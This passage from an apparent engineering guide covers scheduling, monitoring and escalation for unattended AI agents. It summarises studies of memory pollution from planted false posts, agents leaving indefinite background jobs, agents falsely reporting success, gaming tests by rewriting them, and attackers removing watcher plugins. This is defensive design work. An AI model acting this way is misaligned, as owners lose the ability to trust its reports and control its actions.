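| Event | CronJob | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| The previous run is still going | Starts another by default; can instead skip it or replace the old run | Never starts a second copy |
| The scheduler was off at the start time | Starts the run late, unless the owner sets a deadline for starting | Skips the run, unless the owner turns on catch-up |
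| It missed many start times | Logs an error and does not start the run if it missed more than 100 | Runs once if catch-up is on |
| The owner names no time zone | Uses the local time zone of the Kubernetes control software | Uses the machine's local time zone |

The maintenance agent should skip a run if the previous one is still going, because two runs could both find replica 14 down and both ask to restart it. In both systems, however, a skipped run can still start late. If a run lasts from 12:00 to 12:17, a systemd timer by default starts the 12:15 run as soon as the first one finishes, and another at 12:30. Enabling `DeferReactivation` makes the timer wait until 12:30. A CronJob that skips overlaps can also start the 12:15 run late if its starting deadline has not passed.

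Whether a missed run is worth catching up on depends on the task. The Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a twice-daily backup that is still useful up to eight hours late. If the maintenance agent misses 12 runs during a three-hour outage, it needs only one run with current metrics afterward, because the other 11 would add no new information.

A starting deadline for this agent also has to leave enough time for the run to finish before the next one starts. A late run can't overlap the next one if D + L + K ≤ T, where D is the longest acceptable delay, L the time limit, K the time allowed for a forced stop and T the period between starts. With L = 10 minutes, K = 30 seconds and T = 15 minutes, a four-minute deadline fits but a five-minute one does not. The four-minute deadline also avoids the 100-run rule, because Kubernetes then counts only the starts missed within the last four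 minutes. Without a deadline, the agent would reach the limit after about 25 hours of downtime.

Suspending a Kubernetes CronJob does not stop a run that has already started. When somebody lifts the suspension, Kubernetes immediately schedules the missed runs, unless the CronJob has a starting deadline.

Even a CronJob that forbids overlaps can't guarantee exactly one run. Kubernetes warns that it may occasionally create two runs for one start time, or none. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, even a task set to run a single copy may sometimes start the same program twice. The launcher's lock catches most duplicates, but it needs an expiry time so that a crashed launcher doesn't block every later run. In the example, the lock expires after 11 minutes, which is long enough to cover the forced stop. The lock can also carry a number that rises by one each time a launcher takes it. If the broker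 refuses any request with a lower number than the highest it has received, a run that stalls and resumes after losing its lock can't restart anything. The lock doesn't prevent repeated restarts within one run, so the restart itself needs to be safe to repeat.

Clock changes cause fewer problems for a 15-minute timetable than for a daily one. If a daily job is set for 2:30 a.m. local time, that time may not occur on the day the clocks go forward and may occur twice on the day they go back. Setting the schedule in Coordinated Universal Time, which has no daylight saving, avoids this. A timer can also count elapsed time, for instance by starting each run 15 minutes after the last one ended. This prevents overlaps, but if every run took its full 10 minutes, there would be only about 58 runs a day.

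### Retrying after a failure

Kubernetes retries a failed task after 10 seconds, then doubles the delay before each further retry, up to six minutes. By default it gives up after six retries. Those six delays add up to 630 seconds, so a 10-minute deadline, which Kubernetes applies across all the retries, would end the task before the sixth. In systemd, the start timeout applies to each attempt, so three attempts with a 10-minute timeout could take 30 minutes.

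These delays are the same for every task. If a brief outage at a model provider makes 50 agents fail at the same moment, all 50 will retry together after 10 seconds and again 20 seconds later, which can overload the provider just as it recovers. The usual remedy is to randomize each delay. For example, before retry n, a harness could wait a random time chosen uniformly between 0 and min(360, 10 × 2<sup>n−1</sup>) seconds.

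Retrying a whole run of the maintenance agent makes little sense. The next run is never more than 15 minutes away, and a retry might repeat a restart request that the failed run had already made. The owners could turn off retries for the run and let the harness repeat only model calls and requests for metrics, within the original deadline.

### What the timetable can cost

An unattended agent needs a spending limit as well as a time limit, because a run stuck in a fast loop can spend a lot in a minute. The time limit is still needed to stop a run that hangs without spending anything. Suppose each run may make up to 20 model calls, and each call may send up to 10,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and receive up to 1,000. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, one call costs at most $0.03, and a run costs at most $0.60.

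| Limit | Per run | Per day (96 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
| Model calls | 20 | 1,920 |
| Model cost | $0.60 | $57.60 |

Forced stops could add another 48 minutes a day. Most runs will find nothing wrong and may need only three calls, so a quiet day would cost $8.64. The owners could therefore cap daily spending at $15, which leaves room for 12 runs that use their whole allowance.

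A simple cap could run out during a long incident, when the agent is most useful. An attacker might also exhaust it by filling the logs with puzzling lines. The owners can prevent this by reserving three calls for each remaining run of the day and letting longer runs use only what is left over. The proxy that holds the model's key should enforce the cap and deduct each call's highest possible cost before sending it. If it counted only completed calls, several calls sent at once could exceed the cap, as the simultaneous transfers did in AWS's Dogwood example.

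Now suppose the metrics server stops replying at midnight, and every run hangs while waiting for it. By 8 a.m., 32 runs should have started. What the owners find depends on the rules they chose:

| Rule | State just before 8 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Allow overlaps, no deadline | 32 hung runs, holding up to 16 GB of memory |
| Skip overlaps, no deadline | 1 hung run and 31 skipped ones |
| Replace the old run, no deadline | 31 runs stopped by their successors and 1 still hung |
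| Skip overlaps, 10-minute deadline | 32 failed runs and none still going |

With the deadline, the agent resumes work at the first start after the metrics server recovers. Without it, the agent may never resume under the second rule, because a single hung run can block every later one until somebody kills it. The deadline does not alert anyone that the replicas have gone unwatched all night, so health monitoring has to do that. Even when everything works, a replica that fails just after a check waits up to 15 minutes for the next one, and a single hung run can double that wait.

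### Several agents on one machine

With several agents, the owners can give each one fixed start times or let a queue decide which run goes next. A fixed timetable is easier to check, but adding up the running times doesn't show whether the runs will fit. Suppose a machine has memory for one run at a time. A maintenance agent uses it for up to 40 minutes of each hour, in runs that leave gaps of only five minutes, and a reporting agent needs up to 20 minutes every hour. The total is no more than an hour, but if a report starts at 12:10 and takes the full 20 minutes, it holds the machine until 12:30, and the 12:15 maintenance run can't start.

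A priority queue only decides which waiting run starts next, so it doesn't solve this on its own. To start the maintenance agent, it would have to interrupt the report and perhaps lose the work. It would be better to split the report into short pieces, or to add enough memory for both agents and cap how much each may use.

Queues are more useful when work arrives irregularly, such as when alerts trigger some runs. They need a rule that raises a run's priority as it waits, or a stream of urgent work could delay a routine run forever. They should also hold at most one waiting run per agent, so that an outage doesn't leave a backlog. No agent should be able to set its own priority, since an agent following a planted instruction could then push other agents' work aside.

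Both schedulers need some adjustment when agents share a machine. A CronJob's overlap rule covers only its own runs, so Kubernetes always lets different agents run at the same time. To queue them, the owners can create each task suspended and have a separate controller release it. By default, systemd groups timers within a one-minute window to save power, so several agents tend to start at once. The owners can shorten that window and give each timer a fixed offset. Fixed offsets are probably enough for a handful of agents with known limits.

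### Timed jobs and wake-up runs

Shapira and colleagues describe two ways OpenClaw can run an agent without a user's request. Timed jobs start at set times, can run in a separate session with its own conversation history, and can send their results to a chosen channel. Heartbeats run every half hour, by default in the main session, where the user talks to the agent. In each heartbeat, OpenClaw prompts the model to work through a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw hides from the user.

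OpenClaw also keeps the prompt and the tool calls out of the chat window. A user may therefore see no sign that the agent has read 20 messages, even though their text is now in the model's context for its next answer. Sharing a session with the user's conversation helps a personal assistant, because an agent that knows what its user has been discussing can better judge which new messages matter. The maintenance agent has no such conversation, so it loses nothing by running in a separate session.

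The shared session also gives outsiders a way to influence the agent. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces how harmful material can pass from what an agent reads into its actions and stored state. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures one such path, in which an agent reads a false claim during a wake-up run and later repeats it to its user as advice. The false claims contained no instructions to the agent, so a filter for planted commands would not have blocked them.

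### The memory-pollution experiments

Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and gave five OpenClaw agents access to it. All five used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same tools, but their configured personalities ranged from bold to sceptical. Nine scenarios each contained one false or misleading post. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted fictional financial products with hidden weaknesses, and three cited academic papers that did not exist. After the wake-up run, the researchers gave the agent a related task and counted it as misled if it followed the post without mentioning the problem.

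For posts that appeared to come from a moderator and had only approving comments, the bold agent was misled in 61% of tests and the sceptical one in 17% when the task came straight afterwards in the same session. The approving comments mattered more than the moderator's status. Giving the agents a web search tool made little difference overall, partly because they could choose not to use it.

The next experiment tested whether the false claims survived into a new session. After the wake-up run, the agent did some ordinary tasks, and the researchers asked it, with varying insistence, to save what it had learned. They ended the session, opened a new one and set the task. In another version, the misleading post was mixed with 19 harmless ones. The table gives results without web search. The percentages are consistent with 45 tests per cell, one for each agent in each scenario.

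| Request to save | Saved, single post | Misled later | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Names the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The figures for one post in 20 better reflect ordinary use, and they are much lower. They also rest on few cases (the 18% is eight tests out of 45), so the dip at "direct instruction" is probably noise. Web search helped more here than in the same-session test. It cut the highest rate from 76% to 42% with a single post, and from 18% to 11% with one post in 20.

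The zeros in the first row show that the agents gave none of the bad advice in a new session when they had saved nothing. An agent may still be unsafe even if its user never asks it to save, because OpenClaw can be set to save material by itself before it shortens a long session. The test without a save request did not produce any such saves, so it doesn't cover this case.

All the agents used one model, and the same model judged whether they had been misled, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. They tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. OpenClaw later began removing wake-up exchanges from the session's record if they end in the silent acknowledgement. This should weaken the effect within a session, but it can't remove a claim that the agent has already written to its memory file.

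Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, labelling each memory with its source, showing users what happens in the background, running wake-ups in an isolated context and checking background material before the agent relies on it for sensitive tasks. Their results most strongly support controlling what enters long-term memory, because no false claim reached a new session without being saved. Isolation would stop false claims from spreading through the shared session, but they could still spread through memory if the isolated run can write to the same memory file.

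The maintenance agent already starts each run in a fresh container, so false information can pass from one run to the next only through its notes. The owners could replace the notes' free text with fixed fields for the replica's number, the time, the action and the result, and have the harness fill them in from the broker's replies. A false claim in a log line then couldn't be copied into the notes. The agent could no longer record unusual observations for later, but that seems a minor loss for a job this narrow.

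### Schedules that an agent creates

An agent that can create a scheduled job can act after its run has ended. If it uses a five-minute grant to set up a daily job, the job may still be running a year later. Permission to create or edit schedules is therefore a standing permission, however briefly the agent holds it. It also widens the agent's permissions if the scheduler runs the new job under a more powerful account.

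Agents can create such jobs without anyone intending harm. Shapira and colleagues asked an agent, Ash, to record the time of each check in a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher who did not own the agents told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and Flux set up a timed job to check for new messages indefinitely.

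The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost less than a dollar at the prices assumed above. More seriously, casual requests left permanent processes on the owners' machines. This was easy because the agents had unrestricted command access and the machines were always on. Deleting the container after every run would have ended the scripts, but not a job registered with a scheduler outside the container.

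The simplest rule is to give the agent no access to the scheduler, and most narrow agents can work this way. The maintenance agent might have a good reason to ask for an extra run, however, for instance to check replica 14 a few minutes after restarting it. In the constructed example, the owners could add a small scheduling broker that accepts only a start time and applies these rules:

- The request creates one run, never a repeating job.
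- The run must start within 10 minutes, last no more than two minutes and end before the next regular run.
- It uses the approved manifest, with no grants carried over from the run that asked for it.
- It can't request another extra run.
- The agent gets no more than four extra runs a day, and their cost counts towards the same daily cap.

At worst, these runs add eight minutes of running time and $2.40 a day. The agent can't cancel or change an existing job, because it could then switch itself off by moving its next run to next year. The checklist that a wake-up run follows needs the same protection as the schedule. An agent that can rewrite the checklist can give every later run a new task without changing the schedule.

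## Health reporting and failure detection

The maintenance agent's owners need to know when a scheduled run fails or goes unprotected. A single "healthy" flag can't show this because it combines four questions that can have different answers. The signals below are from the constructed example.

| Question | Signal | Producer | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the process alive? | A liveness signal every 30 seconds during a run | The harness | A harness that keeps sending while its main task hangs |
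| Is it ready for work? | A test that the model, metrics server and broker respond | The launcher, before the run | A service that fails a minute later or returns old data |
| Is it making progress? | The time of the last completed request | The proxy outside the container | A model that repeats a useless step |
| Is its containment in force? | Forbidden actions, which should fail | A script that the launcher runs in the sandbox | A gap that the script doesn't try |

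If the metrics server hangs at 12:02, the harness may keep sending its signal while it waits, even though it is making no progress. A GitLab job that has fallen back to running without its sandbox may do its work normally, so only a containment check would reveal the fault. In the example, the launcher runs the owners' boundary-test script in each new container before it starts the harness. If a forbidden action succeeds, the launcher cancels the run and raises an alarm.

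### Watchdogs and probes

A watchdog is a timer that acts unless the program it guards keeps resetting it. In systemd, an owner sets the timeout with `WatchdogSec`, and the service must send a keep-alive message before the time runs out. In Kubernetes, a program on each machine, the kubelet, instead checks the container by regularly running a command in it or sending it a network request. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* distinguishes liveness probes, which find containers that need a restart, from readiness probes, which find containers that should not receive traffic for now.

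| | systemd watchdog | Kubernetes liveness probe | Kubernetes readiness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | The service chooses | 10 seconds by default | 10 seconds by default |
| Timeout | `WatchdogSec`, off by default | 1 second per check by default | 1 second per check by default |
| Misses before action | One gap longer than the timeout | 3 in a row by default | 3 in a row by default |
| Consequence | Kills the service; restarts it if the owner has enabled that | Kills the container and applies its restart policy | Stops sending traffic; the container keeps running |

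systemd's *sd_watchdog_enabled(3)* recommends sending the keep-alive at half the timeout, which leaves a margin for a late message. For programs that start slowly, Kubernetes adds a startup probe, which holds back the other two until it succeeds.

A probe detects only what its author chose to test. Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* describes a container that deletes a file 30 seconds after it starts. The kubelet checks for the file every 5 seconds and restarts the container after three failures, so detection takes 10 to 15 seconds. If the program hung without deleting the file, every check would still succeed. Kubernetes also treats a missing probe as a success, and a probe that tests a network port passes even if the container closes the connection immediately.

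Neither system's mechanism fits the maintenance agent without changes. The systemd watchdog becomes active only when a service has finished starting, and a `oneshot` service counts as starting until its program exits, so the watchdog never monitors it. A readiness probe wouldn't help because it stops incoming traffic, and the agent receives none. In the example, the supervisor that keeps the 10-minute clock therefore also listens for the harness's signal and forwards it to a monitor, a small program on another machine that alerts the owners.

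The owners also have to decide which part of the harness sends the signal. A separate thread keeps sending it even when the main loop hangs, but if the main loop sends it between steps, a two-minute model reply looks like a crash. The owners could use the separate thread to check liveness and the proxy's record to check progress, with a longer limit for progress, such as four minutes without a completed request.

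### How long detection takes

Suppose the monitor expects a report every 15 minutes and raises an alarm after three misses. If the agent fails just after its noon report, the misses come at 12:15, 12:30 and 12:45, so detection takes 45 minutes. If it fails just before 12:15, detection takes 30 minutes. In general, with an interval T and an alarm after n misses, detection takes between (n − 1)T and nT. For the 30-second signal with an alarm after three misses, that is 60 to 90 seconds.

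The fast signal exists only during a run, so the owners still need the 15-minute report to catch a run that never starts. The launcher should send that report when the run begins, because a report sent at the end could arrive anywhere within a 10-minute range, which would make it harder to tell when one is late.

Waiting for three misses in a row before raising an alarm makes false alarms rare. If the network loses each report independently with probability 0.01, it loses three in a row with probability 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million. At 96 reports a day, that would cause a false alarm about once in 29 years, whereas raising an alarm after a single miss would cause one almost daily.

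Real losses tend to come in clusters, because whatever stopped one report is often still there when the next is due. If the network still loses 1% of the reports that follow a successful one, but half of those that follow a loss, the probability of three losses in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. That is 2,500 times higher than if losses were independent, and it produces a false alarm about every four days. A shorter interval makes the clustering worse, because a two-minute network fault removes at least three 30-second signals in a row but at most one 15-minute report. The supervisor runs on the agent's own machine and doesn't depend on the network, so it can act after three missed signals while the monitor waits longer.

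Failures can also occur in many programs at once. If 50 agents stop reporting in the same minute, a broken network or monitor is more likely the cause than 50 separate crashes. The Kubernetes documentation warns of a more damaging case, where badly designed liveness probes restart containers under heavy load and leave the others with more work. If four of the example's 20 replicas restarted at once, each of the other 16 would carry 25% more traffic and might fail its own probe.

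### Silence and "nothing to report"

If a monitor receives nothing, the run may have found no problem, crashed or never started, or its report may have gone missing. OpenClaw's hidden acknowledgement after an uneventful wake-up run leaves its user with this ambiguity. The remedy is to require a message from every run, including those that find nothing. For the run due at 12:15, the monitor could interpret the messages as follows:

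| Launcher's message | Supervisor's message by 12:26 | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Nothing to report | The run finished and found no fault |
| Started | Stopped at the deadline | The run hung |
| Started | None | The supervisor, machine or network failed during the run |
| Skipped | None expected | An earlier run still holds the lock |
| Not ready | None expected | A service that the run needs is down |
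| None | None | The timer, machine, network or monitor failed |

A "nothing to report" message should include the run's number and how many of the 20 replicas the agent checked. The supervisor can take that count from the proxy's record. If the model wrote the message, it could report no problems overnight without having fetched any metrics.

### Why an agent's report of success is weak evidence

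Agents often report success when they have failed. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models 69 programming projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and graded every step with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent. They then labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and mentioned no shortcoming.

Agents claimed completion in 73% of the steps that passed, so a claim was only 1.4 times as common after success as after failure. Overall, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of those that agents claimed were complete. The failure rate for claimed completions varied widely between models, and was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 82% for Grok 4.7. These figures don't transfer directly to the maintenance agent, because the steps were much harder than restarting a replica and a single failed check usually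 failed the whole step.

Tests that an agent writes add little evidence that its work is correct. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents add features in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Zeng and colleagues explain that an agent's tests repeat its own reading of the task, including any mistake. One agent reversed the arguments of a mail command to satisfy a test it had written, contrary to the standard in its workspace.

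Asking the agent to check again may not help either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) includes a real session in which a developer asked the agent to review a task item by item. The agent reported 10 of 10 items complete, and the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column. A report can also be wrong about the result even when the agent did the work. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and reported "Done".

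A coordinating agent's summary of its sub-agents' work can also be unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can relay sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they support letting the monitor act at once when the maintenance agent reports failure and making it wait for a check when the agent reports success.

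### Checking the result from outside

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, builds this rule into the stages of a job. A worker's own report can move its attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and the job counts as complete only when independent evidence confirms it. For a restart of replica 14, the constructed check could work like this:

1. The broker records when the replica's current process started, then restarts the replica.
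2. It waits for a process with a later start time.
3. A separate checker loads an ordinary customer page from the replica three times over 30 seconds.
4. The broker records success only if all three attempts work, whatever the agent reported.

Jarmak distinguishes checks that didn't run properly on the right item from checks that ran but couldn't tell good work from bad. Comparing process start times guards against the first problem, because an old process that still responds would otherwise pass as a successful restart. Loading a customer page helps with the second, because a replica can pass a simple health test while its pages fail.

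Even a good check can pass a faulty result. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that made a data store six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. They also note that the assumptions behind a check become outdated as software changes, and that adding more reviewing agents doesn't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete information. The maintenance agent's owners would need to update the page test whenever the website changes.

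Agents may also make fewer false claims of success when another party can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared the claims of customer-service agents with the final state of the database. False claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state. This only suggests that the second check helped, because telecom was the only setting that had one and it also differed from the others in other ways.

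Having another language model read the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tested how many false claims a reviewer would find by examining the most suspicious 10% of transcripts. With the best model-based judge, the reviewer would have found 13% of them. With a simple classifier trained on word patterns, the reviewer would have found 72%, although half the transcripts it flagged were false alarms. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true, and giving them the full task specification did not raise the best score. Newer models may judge better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

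### Self-audits and separate watchers

Checking a restart doesn't reveal what else the agent did during the run. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two broader ways to monitor an OpenClaw agent. One is a self-audit, in which the agent runs scheduled jobs that inspect its own machine. A daily scan looks for unusual processes, outside connections, changed folders and settings that differ from a recorded baseline, and the agent sends the results to its administrators.

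This audit is easy to install, but the agent being audited controls it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit depends on the model following its instructions, and that an attacker could tell the agent to remove all its safety skills (the add-on instructions and scripts that include the audit). A daily scan would also be slow for the maintenance agent, which could complete 96 runs between scans.

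ClawKeeper instead uses the Watcher, a second OpenClaw agent that only monitors the first. It receives the working agent's conversation and tool calls as they happen. In the published examples, it paused the agent and checked with the user when the agent was about to run a dangerous command or had made too many tool calls in one turn. It also stopped a run that kept retrying a failed command.

The Watcher is harder to disable because instructions to the working agent can't uninstall it. But the working agent installs it, and plugins inside that agent supply the Watcher's information. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers can remove such plugins, which would leave the Watcher running without that information. The Watcher pauses work by signalling the working agent, so pausing also depends on that agent's software. A watcher would be safer if it got its information from the proxy and broker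 and stopped runs through the supervisor, which can kill the container without the agent's cooperation.

It's unclear from the published tests how much the Watcher adds. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the 20 attacks in each of seven categories, but these results are for the whole system and don't compare the Watcher with a self-audit. All 140 cases were attacks, so they don't show how often ClawKeeper would interrupt harmless work. In another test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% over 100 attacks as it updated its own rules. These updates could also be a weakness if an attacker can feed the Watcher misleading examples.

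An ordinary program could do much of this work for the maintenance agent. Counting tool calls and stopping repeated retries don't require a language model, and persuasive text can't change a program's fixed rules. ClawKeeper also compares hashes of OpenClaw's configuration files to detect changes, as the launcher already does for the manifest. A matching hash confirms that the file is the approved one, but not that the kernel enforces it, so the containment script is still necessary.

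### What watches the watcher

A watcher can also crash, and its silence then looks the same as having no problems to report. Any watcher added to check it can crash too, so the chain should end with something simple that people test regularly. In the example, the supervisor watches the harness, and the monitor checks that the supervisor's messages arrive on schedule. The monitor contains no language model, only a timetable and a way to contact the owners.

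The monitor should share as little as possible with the agent it watches. Jarmak discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data. Similarly, a power cut would stop both the agent and the monitor if they ran on the same machine. The monitor therefore needs its own machine, login and, if possible, network connection for sending alarms.

Each morning, the monitor tells the owners how many messages it expected and how many it received. If the count doesn't arrive, the monitor itself may have failed. People can easily overlook a missing count, so a second monitor at another site could check the first one every minute. Once a week, the owners should withhold a run's messages and confirm that the alarm reaches someone's phone. Otherwise, a wrong phone number could go unnoticed until the first real failure.

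## Escalation to an automated reviewer or a person

A health check can show that replica 14 is down and that restarting it didn't help. If the maintenance agent then needs to do something its manifest doesn't allow, it has to escalate.

### When to escalate

The owners in the constructed example use five triggers.

| Trigger | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside the manifest | The agent asks to delete files on replica 14 | The policy engine |
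| Irreversible effect | The files have no backup | A broker's list of permanent actions |
| Low confidence in the diagnosis | The logs report a full disk, but the metrics show free space | A program that compares the two |
| Repeated failure | Two restarts within an hour didn't help | The restart broker's count |
| Spent budget | The run has used all 20 model calls | The proxy that holds the model's key |

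Ordinary programs detect all the conditions that trigger escalation, because an agent that has misread the situation may see no reason to ask. When the budget runs out, the proxy also has to send the escalation request, since the agent can no longer call its model.

Confidence is the hardest to measure, and there is little good evidence for relying on the model's own estimate. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model escalated as if it were more accurate than it was. The models also differed in how much accuracy they required before acting. When the prompt stated the likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini began to prefer acting at about 53% and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. These are small models,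 and newer ones may do better, but size and family didn't predict the behaviour. A disagreement between two separate measurements is probably a better trigger for escalation than the model's own estimate.

### One request from start to expiry

Suppose replica 14's disk is full. The owners have built a second broker that can empty one cache folder on each replica. The ceiling permits this but the manifest doesn't, so every use needs a decision. At 12:04 the agent asks to empty the folder, and the constructed routine goes as follows:

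1. **Freeze.** The disk broker stores the exact request with a list of the files it would delete. It deletes nothing and tells the agent that the request is pending.
2. **Assemble the evidence.** The broker collects the disk's free space, the age and size of the files, and the state of the other 19 replicas. It attaches the agent's explanation but labels it as untrusted.
3. **Choose the reviewer.** A fixed table sends reversible actions on a single replica to an automated reviewer and irreversible ones to the engineer on call. These files have no backup, so the engineer gets the request.
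4. **Decide.** The engineer can approve, refuse or suggest something narrower, such as deleting only files more than a week old. A narrower version counts as a new request.
5. **Expire.** An approval covers one deletion within 15 minutes. The broker checks the list again just before acting and refuses if new files have appeared.

The run may end before the engineer replies, and its grants close when the run ends. The approval therefore goes to the broker, which can delete the files without the agent. The 12:15 run will find replica 14 still down and probably send the same request. The broker has to detect the duplicate, or it will page the engineer about the same disk every 15 minutes.

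If the engineer doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the broker pages a colleague. After 30 minutes the request expires, and the broker treats it as refused. Replica 14 stays down and the other 19 each carry about 5% more traffic, which a healthy service can tolerate.

If requests were approved on timeout, the agent would delete the files because nobody had looked at them. An attacker who could plant a log line could trigger a request at 3 a.m., when nobody was likely to read it, or send so many that some expired unread. Every request would be approved if the paging system broke. If waiting would do too much harm, for example because half the replicas were down, the owners should decide beforehand which action is acceptable and put it in the manifest.

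Claude Code ends an unattended run when its automated reviewer has refused too often and there is nobody to ask, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex tells the agent whether its reviewer refused or timed out, and that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The owners should record refusals and timeouts separately, because frequent timeouts suggest that they have too few reviewers.

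### Weighing a mistake against a review

The choice between acting and escalating can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right, q the probability that the reviewer decides correctly, L the loss from a wrong decision, R the cost of the review and D the cost of the delay. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating costs R + D + (1 − q)L. The agent should therefore escalate when

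p < q − (R + D)/L

With a perfect reviewer and no separate penalty for delay, this becomes the rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive, p < 1 − R/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a rule of the same form with an imperfect reviewer, for an agent that can pass its task to a stronger model. The version here assumes that refusing a good action does as much harm as approving a bad one, which overstates the harm from review when a refusal only delays the action.

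The amounts below are invented.

| | Empty the cache folder | Restart the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong (L) | $2,000 | $40 |
| Review and delay (R + D) | $20 | $20 |
| Reviewer's accuracy (q) | 98% | 98% |
| Escalate if p is below | 97% | 48% |
| Estimated p | 95% | 90% |
| Expected cost of acting | $100 | $4 |
| Expected cost of escalating | $60 | $20.80 |

The agent should escalate the deletion and request the restart without a review, even though it is more confident about the deletion.

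This depends on knowing p precisely. If the true probability that the deletion is right were 98% instead of 95%, acting would be cheaper. Suppose the owners have records of 100 similar deletions, three of which were wrong. A 95% interval for the error rate then runs from about 1% to 8.5%, which includes the 3% at which the decision changes. An overconfident model that puts p at 99% when it is really 89% would go ahead with the deletion, at an expected cost of $220.

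Training can teach a model the arithmetic but can't supply the probability it needs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned one model to compare the costs explicitly, and it made almost no errors when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The owners would do better to work through the rule once for each type of action, using cautious estimates, and write the answers into the broker's table. They should require review of any action that could cause a loss they couldn't recover from, whatever the estimate.

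### Adding the options to wait or do nothing

Sometimes the best response to a fault is to gather more evidence or leave the system alone. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a program choose whether to carry out a repair, escalate, wait for evidence or deliberately do nothing.

They use a constrained Markov decision process, a model of successive decisions in which each choice affects the situation that follows. The program looks for a policy π that solves

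maximise E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>] subject to E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup>c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ ε

The reward r is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and negative for a repair that fails or makes things worse. The cost c counts those bad repairs, which the paper calls false remediations. The factor γ gives later results less weight, and the operator chooses the limit ε.

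Before ranking the possible repairs, the program scores each for blast radius, difficulty of reversal and uncertainty. The uncertainty score measures how much five separately trained predictors disagree. The program rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on any score, however likely it is to work. In one example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70, compared with 0.10 for clearing the cache, and is much harder to undo.

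A learned gate then compares the best remaining repair with the estimated benefit of escalating. It favours escalation when the diagnosis is doubtful or the service is critical, and favours acting when the on-call staff are busy. In a simulated network fault in a payment service, the program rejected a restart because the restart's irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

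Dai and colleagues tested the method on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system made of 41 services. They injected 11 kinds of fault, collected 8,320 decision records from 1,664 events, and held back 15% for testing. A simulated operator made the decisions in the training data.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook (a list of standard repairs) | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
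| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full method with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full method with the adaptive gate | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The paper's main result, a 39% cut in false remediations, comes from comparing the full method with a runbook that never escalates. The paper also counts incidents as resolved when a person fixed them after an escalation. In a fairer test, each learned method was set to escalate about 34% of decisions. The full method's false remediation rate was then 11.4%, against 13.8% for its best rival, which is still a useful gain.

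The measured rate exceeded the limit ε. It was 11.2% with a limit of 10% and 7.8% with a limit of 5%. Dai and colleagues say their bound is not a formal guarantee, since it requires past records to cover the situations that arise later.

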